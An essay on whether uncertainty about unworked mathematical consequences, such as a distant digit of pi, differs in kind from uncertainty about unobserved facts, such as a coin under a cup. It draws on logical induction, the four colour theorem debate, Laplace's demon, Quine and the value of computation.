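Corfield thought that logical induction missed one of the most interesting questions, which is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. He thought much of this belief comes from analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped develop logical induction, replied that the market does respond to some analogies. If an efficient program can write out two series of hard statements, and the corresponding statements are usually both true or both false, then the prices in one series will come to reflect the prices in the other. Michael Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use come in such series.

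Shulman's doubt is hard to dismiss here because the twin prime conjecture is a single statement. Its price will approach $1 if the axioms prove it and $0 if they refute it, but the criterion doesn't determine how much the price should rise on the day the deductive process outputs Zhang's theorem.

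## Is a missing consequence different in kind from a missing fact?

In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues describe, the price of a contract that pays $1 if a particular distant digit of pi is 7 approaches 10 cents. That is also a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if a particular ball is drawn at random from ten. If the same bets are reasonable in both cases, it isn't obvious why the uncertainty should differ in kind.

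### What thinking can't supply

The most direct reason to see a difference in kind is that thinking alone can supply a missing consequence but not a missing fact. Suppose a coin has landed under a cup, and a person knows only that someone tossed it. Everything she can validly derive is consistent with both heads and tails. The definition of pi, however, allows only one digit at each position, so she could calculate a digit she doesn't know.

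Missing facts and missing consequences also seem to differ in their alternatives. If the coin shows heads, there is still a consistent world where it shows tails, perhaps because the person who tossed it pushed a little harder. The fifth decimal digit of pi is 9, and it is much harder to describe a world where it is 8. Curved space would change the circles people can draw, but pi is the ratio for circles on a flat plane. Pi also equals 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ...), so for the digit to be 8, these fractions would have to add up differently. Adding fractions comes down to counting, so the description would eventually contradict itself.

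Saul Kripke's 1970 lectures complicate this second argument. On his view, water is H₂O in every possible world, because a liquid with a different composition would not be water, however similar it looked. Yet chemists needed experiments to find out what water is made of. A chemist in 1700 could have reasoned forever from "water is an element" without contradicting herself. The same is true of someone who had only the Peano axioms and denied the strengthened Ramsey theorem. So being true in every possible world isn't enough to make something a missing consequence. Its denial must also conflict with the person's own information in a way that reasoning could expose. The second argument therefore also depends on what thinking can supply.

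A third argument is that the usual method of updating can fail for mathematical claims. To find how likely rain is if the barometer is falling, we can take the possible worlds where the barometer is falling and calculate the share in which it rains. We could try the same method to find how likely it is that P equals NP if the trillionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit is actually even, there are no possible worlds where it is odd, so the share is zero divided by zero.

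Common sense suggests that the digit is irrelevant to P and NP, so the credence should stay the same. But common sense is less helpful when the statements are related, as with the probability that 1 = 2 given that 7 = 11. Subtracting 7 from both sides of 7 = 11 gives 0 = 4, dividing by 4 gives 0 = 1, and adding 1 gives 1 = 2, which suggests a probability of 1. But anyone who can follow these steps also knows that 1 and 2 are different, and has no obvious reason to give up that belief instead of one of the steps.

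Logical induction removes part of this difficulty. It defines the credence in A given B as the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, which works whenever the price of B is above zero, even if B later turns out to be false. The difficulty remains for statements already refuted, such as 7 = 11. But the usual formula also fails for empirical claims with a probability of zero, so this failure doesn't distinguish logical from empirical uncertainty.

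There is a better reason to think that updating works differently. Before a blood test, a doctor can decide what she would conclude from each possible result, and however long she thinks about it, she won't find out which result she will get. A mathematician who does the same for an unfinished calculation may discover that the answer can't be 7, for example. The more carefully she considers what each answer would imply, the more likely she is to find the right one by accident.

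### Seeing through the cup

Those who think the difference is one of degree can point out that both uncertainties depend on a person's means. An X-ray device that sees through the cup would make the person certain about the coin, and enough computing power would make them certain about the digit, though neither tool would help with the other question. Both answers are already settled, and a bookmaker who has peeked under the cup or computed the digit can take money from someone betting without that knowledge.

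On this view, the test of unlimited computing power looks arbitrary. We could instead ask how much uncertainty would remain if a person had unlimited eyesight but did no further thinking. Uncertainty about the coin would disappear, but uncertainty about the digit would remain. We could then put the part that disappeared in its own category and call it "visual uncertainty."

The natural reply is that the X-ray device gives the person new information, while the computer only works on information she already has. If two people have the same information and one gets a faster computer, she may reach a conclusion sooner, but the other's information supports it just as well. If she gets an X-ray image instead, her information supports a conclusion that the other's doesn't. This seems right and explains why computing power deserves special treatment, but it assumes that we can separate the information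 a person has from what she could get by looking. When she checks her notebook for an intermediate result she wrote down yesterday, it is unclear whether she is remembering or observing.

### Observing a consequence

Most people who want to know 4,739 × 8,216 use a calculator instead of working it out, and read 38,935,624 on the display. Reading a display is an observation, and it can go wrong for the same reasons as reading a thermometer, such as a faulty circuit or poor eyesight. So people often learn consequences by observation, the way they learn facts.

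The four colour theorem made philosophers take this question seriously. In 1852 Francis Guthrie conjectured that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. The mathematicians Appel and Haken proved this in 1976. If the conjecture were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colours. Appel and Haken found a list of 1,834 arrangements of regions and showed that any such map would contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show, for each arrangement, that a map containing it needs only four colours if all smaller maps do. So there is no smallest map that needs five, and the theorem is true. Appel and Haken acknowledge that nobody can check the proof without a computer.

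In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed the nature of mathematical knowledge. Mathematicians had traditionally claimed to know theorems a priori, meaning by reason alone, without evidence from experience. But nobody had gone through every step of this proof. According to Tymoczko, people's belief in the theorem also relied on the premise that carefully written programs reliably produce true results, and the evidence for that premise comes from experience.

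Tyler Burge rejected this view in 1998 by comparing computers to memory. Someone working on a long proof may remember proving a lemma the day before and continue from there. She doesn't test her memory first, and "my memory is reliable" is not a premise of her theorem. Her grounds for the lemma are still the proof itself, which she remembers. Burge thought that people may trust a resource like memory unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that a computer can be such a resource. Appel and Haken's program went through the cases as they would have, only faster. Learning that the machine was faulty would have removed their justification for relying on it, but they didn't need to prove beforehand that it worked.

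Burge's comparison is convincing for people who understand what the program does. It is less convincing for a child with a calculator, who has no idea how the chip multiplies and trusts it because it has been right before. It also fails for a neural network that sorts maps into those that need five colours and those that don't. Even if the network had a perfect record on test maps, nobody could say what steps it follows, so its verdict would be the same sort of evidence as a thermometer reading. If a network writes out a proof, and people check it with a program they understand, as Lean checked Claude's proof of Fermat's last theorem, they can rely on the checker rather than the network. So whether someone learns a consequence by reason or by observation can depend on how well she understands the machine, and understanding is a matter of degree.

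Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that, by his standard, much traditional proof also depends on empirical evidence, because any calculation relies on the person or machine doing it. Swart (1980) argued the opposite, that all mathematical truths are a priori, however people arrive at them. He also proposed a new category between conjectures and theorems.

Part of this disagreement comes from two uses of "a priori". Swart applies the term to truths that reason could establish, while Tymoczko applies it to the grounds people actually have, so both could be right about the four colour theorem. An observation can supply either a consequence or a fact, but only a consequence could also have been worked out by thinking. The calculator example therefore doesn't refute the argument for a difference in kind, but it does show that we can't tell the two uncertainties apart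 by how people resolve them.

### The demon at the coin toss

If determinism is true, the coin may be more like the digit than it seems. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one moment, and was powerful enough to analyse this information. It would be uncertain of nothing and would see the future as plainly as the past. To this intellect, which later writers called Laplace's demon, the result of a coin toss would be the answer to a long calculation.

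Something like this is possible on a small scale. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had a machine built that could toss a coin so that it always landed the same way up. In 1961 Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon completed a wearable computer for predicting roulette. One of them timed the ball and the wheel by pressing a switch with his toe, and the computer estimated where the ball would stop. The other players could see the same ball but couldn't turn what they saw into a prediction, so part of what looked like a missing fact was a consequence they hadn't worked out.

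Determinism does not make every missing fact a missing consequence, though. It implies that the result of the toss follows from the earlier state of the world. For the result to be a missing consequence, it would have to follow from what the person knows, and she doesn't know the exact speed and spin of the coin. If she had the demon's computing power but not the enormous number of facts it knows, she would still have to lift the cup to learn the result.

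The demon could not have worked out these facts from the laws of nature, because the same laws allow many different starting states. Spinoza held that everything follows necessarily from the nature of God, so nothing could have been otherwise. If he was right, and if a perfect reasoner could grasp that nature by thought, she would need no observations and would have no missing facts. Few philosophers now accept Spinoza's view. On the usual interpretations of quantum mechanics, even Laplace's assumption is false, because some events don't follow from any earlier state, and the demon would have to observe them to know about them.

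### Was the whale a fish?

In his 1951 paper *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, W. V. Quine denied that there is a sharp line between statements that are true because of logic or meaning and those that are true because of facts. If he was right, there may be no sharp line between drawing a consequence from one's information and adding to that information.

In 1818, a New York jury decided that whales are fish. State law required the inspection of fish oil, and the merchant Samuel Judd had refused to pay the inspector's fee for whale oil, arguing that whales are not fish. The jury had heard that whales breathe air and suckle their young. It is hard to say whether the jurors lacked a fact about whales or failed to draw a consequence from what they had heard and the meaning of "fish". Quine would have doubted that the question has a definite answer.

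Quine had two main reasons. First, attempts to explain truth by meaning go round in circles. Someone may say that "All bachelors are unmarried" is true by meaning because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. But if they then define synonyms as words we can swap without affecting necessary truths, they seem to assume the idea they set out to explain. Second, we test beliefs together. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers could have blamed Newton's law of gravity, but they looked for an unknown planet and found Neptune. Quine thought that a failed prediction could in principle lead us to revise any belief, including a law of logic. He noted that some people had proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by giving up the law that every statement is either true or false.

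In 1956 H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied to Quine with an example. If somebody claims that a neighbour's three-year-old child understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, we don't believe it, but we know what evidence would change our minds. If he claims that the child is literally an adult, we don't understand what he is claiming. People can sort new examples this way without having learned a list, so the distinction must have some basis, even if some cases are unclear. Quine's picture also seems to need deduction. We can find that an observation conflicts with our beliefs only by deriving a prediction from them, and if the rules of derivation are as open to revision as everything else, it is unclear what counts as a conflict. Quine wrote in 1970 that someone who tries to deny a law of logic "only changes the subject".

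The whale example suggests that the line between missing facts and missing consequences isn't sharp everywhere. But an unclear boundary around "fish" doesn't make it unclear whether 38,935,624 follows from two numbers and the rules of multiplication. Once someone has settled the premises and the rules, no further fact about the world affects what follows from them. Quine's argument therefore applies mainly to which rules a person should accept. That choice, like the one between the Peano axioms and set theory, can change whether a particular statement counts as a missing consequence or a missing fact.

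### Paying to look and paying to compute

Suppose someone can take either a certain $50 or a gamble that pays $100 if she wins and nothing otherwise. In one version, somebody has drawn one of ten balls, four of which are red, and she wins if that ball is red. In the other, she wins if a certain distant digit of pi is 0, 1, 2 or 3. In both versions, her credence that she would win is 0.4. The gamble has an expected value of 0.4 × $100 = $40, so she should take the $50.

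If she could learn the answer first, she would take the gamble when it wins and the $50 when it doesn't. On average, that gives her

0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $50 = $70

She gets $20 more with the answer than without it, so she should pay up to $20 to look at the ball, and up to $20 for a program that computes the digit. The calculation depends only on her credence and the payoffs, so the reason for her uncertainty doesn't affect it.

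Ronald Howard developed this way of valuing outside information in the 1960s. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) applies the same idea to "an internal piece of information", one that comes from thinking. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald laid the foundations for this in 1991, when they defined the value of a computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains this value as the expected improvement in a person's decision if she performs the computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. Once no computation has a positive value, she should stop thinking and act. Running the program for the digit is worth $8 if it costs $12, but −$5 if it costs $25, in which case she should take the $50 without computing anything.

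*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a set of notes on Russell and Wefald's book, lists two cases where computing is pointless. In the first, the time it takes outweighs the benefit. In the second, the result can't change the choice, as would happen here if the safe option paid $100, since no digit would then make the gamble better.

A computation can provide plenty of information and still make no difference to a decision. Suppose a program reveals only whether the digit is even. Two of the five even digits win, and so do two of the five odd ones, so her credence stays at 0.4 and the program is worth nothing to her. Another program reveals whether the digit is below 5. If it is, four of the five possible digits win and the gamble is worth $80. If it isn't, she takes the $50. That gives her $65 on average, so this program is worth $15. Both programs provide exactly 1 bit about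 the digit. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that even if we count only information about the part of the question that matters, the most informative computation may have an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one.

Tuisov treats the output of a computation as an observation that changes a person's beliefs. If she has to decide immediately afterwards, the value of the computation before costs is

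(expected payoff of her best option after the result, averaged over possible results) − (expected payoff of her best option now)

For the digit, this value is $70 − $50 = $20. Tuisov also proves that the value is never negative. The person choosing can always ignore the result and choose what she would have chosen anyway, so she can't expect to do worse. The same proof works for looking at a ball.

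The proof assumes that her present credence of 0.4 equals the average of the credences she might have after computing, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. That holds here, because she gives a probability of 0.4 to becoming certain that she will win and 0.6 to becoming certain that she will lose. It may not hold for a chess player who often talks herself into a bad sacrifice when she analyses a position for only a minute. She might do better on average by trusting her first impression, even if she has a minute to spare.

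Looking only one step ahead can also lead to mistakes. Suppose computing the digit takes two stages that cost $8 each, and the first produces an intermediate number that reveals nothing about the digit. If she considers only what she could do immediately after the first stage, she will see an $8 cost with no benefit and won't start. But the two stages together cost $16 and are worth $20. The same problem would arise with a ball in a box with two locks, so the parallel between looking and computing still holds.

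### When deciding whether to think takes thinking

The two cases differ when she has to decide whether an answer is worth its price. Deciding whether to look at the ball takes some thought but no looking, whereas deciding whether to compute uses the same resource as the computation. Suppose the program costs $18 to run, and she spends $5 worth of time working out that she should run it. Once she runs it, she has spent $23 on an answer worth $20. She could have first considered whether the decision deserved $5 worth of thought, but that would have taken time too, and so on without end. At some point she has to act on a habit or rule of thumb she hasn't evaluated.

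Even if someone else made these choices for her, the problem would still be difficult. Tuisov gives equations for the best sequence of computations, but notes that solving them is generally as hard as solving the original problem. For similar reasons, *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* describes perfect reasoning about what to compute as intractable, but adds that a limited amount of this reasoning can still be better than none or the full amount. One common shortcut is to look only one step ahead, though this can cause mistakes.

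An unlimited reasoner would have none of these difficulties. She would already know the digit, so she would pay nothing for a program to compute it, but she would still pay up to $20 to see the ball. For her, the two uncertainties can't differ merely in degree, because she has only one of them. An X-ray device or the demon's data would help her only by giving her more facts. The argument that thinking can't supply a missing fact therefore applies to her in full, subject to Quine's doubts about which rules she should reason with.

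That argument is much weaker for a bounded person. She can look under a cup in a second, but nobody can compute the googolth digit of pi, so it hardly helps her that thought alone could supply the digit in principle. Only one answer is consistent, but she can't use that to guide her bets because she doesn't know which one it is. If she has intercepted two messages, one encrypted with RSA and the other with a one-time pad, her best chance of reading either of them soon may be to bribe someone for the key. She has to weigh how hard an answer is to get against how useful it would be, and she can't learn either from knowing whether she is missing a fact or a consequence.

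The category can still affect which question she should tackle first. If somebody puts the coin back in his pocket before anyone has looked, the answer may be lost for good. The digit will be the same tomorrow, and anyone with the definition of pi can calculate it then. So if she has time for only one today, and both answers would be equally useful tomorrow, she should look under the cup.
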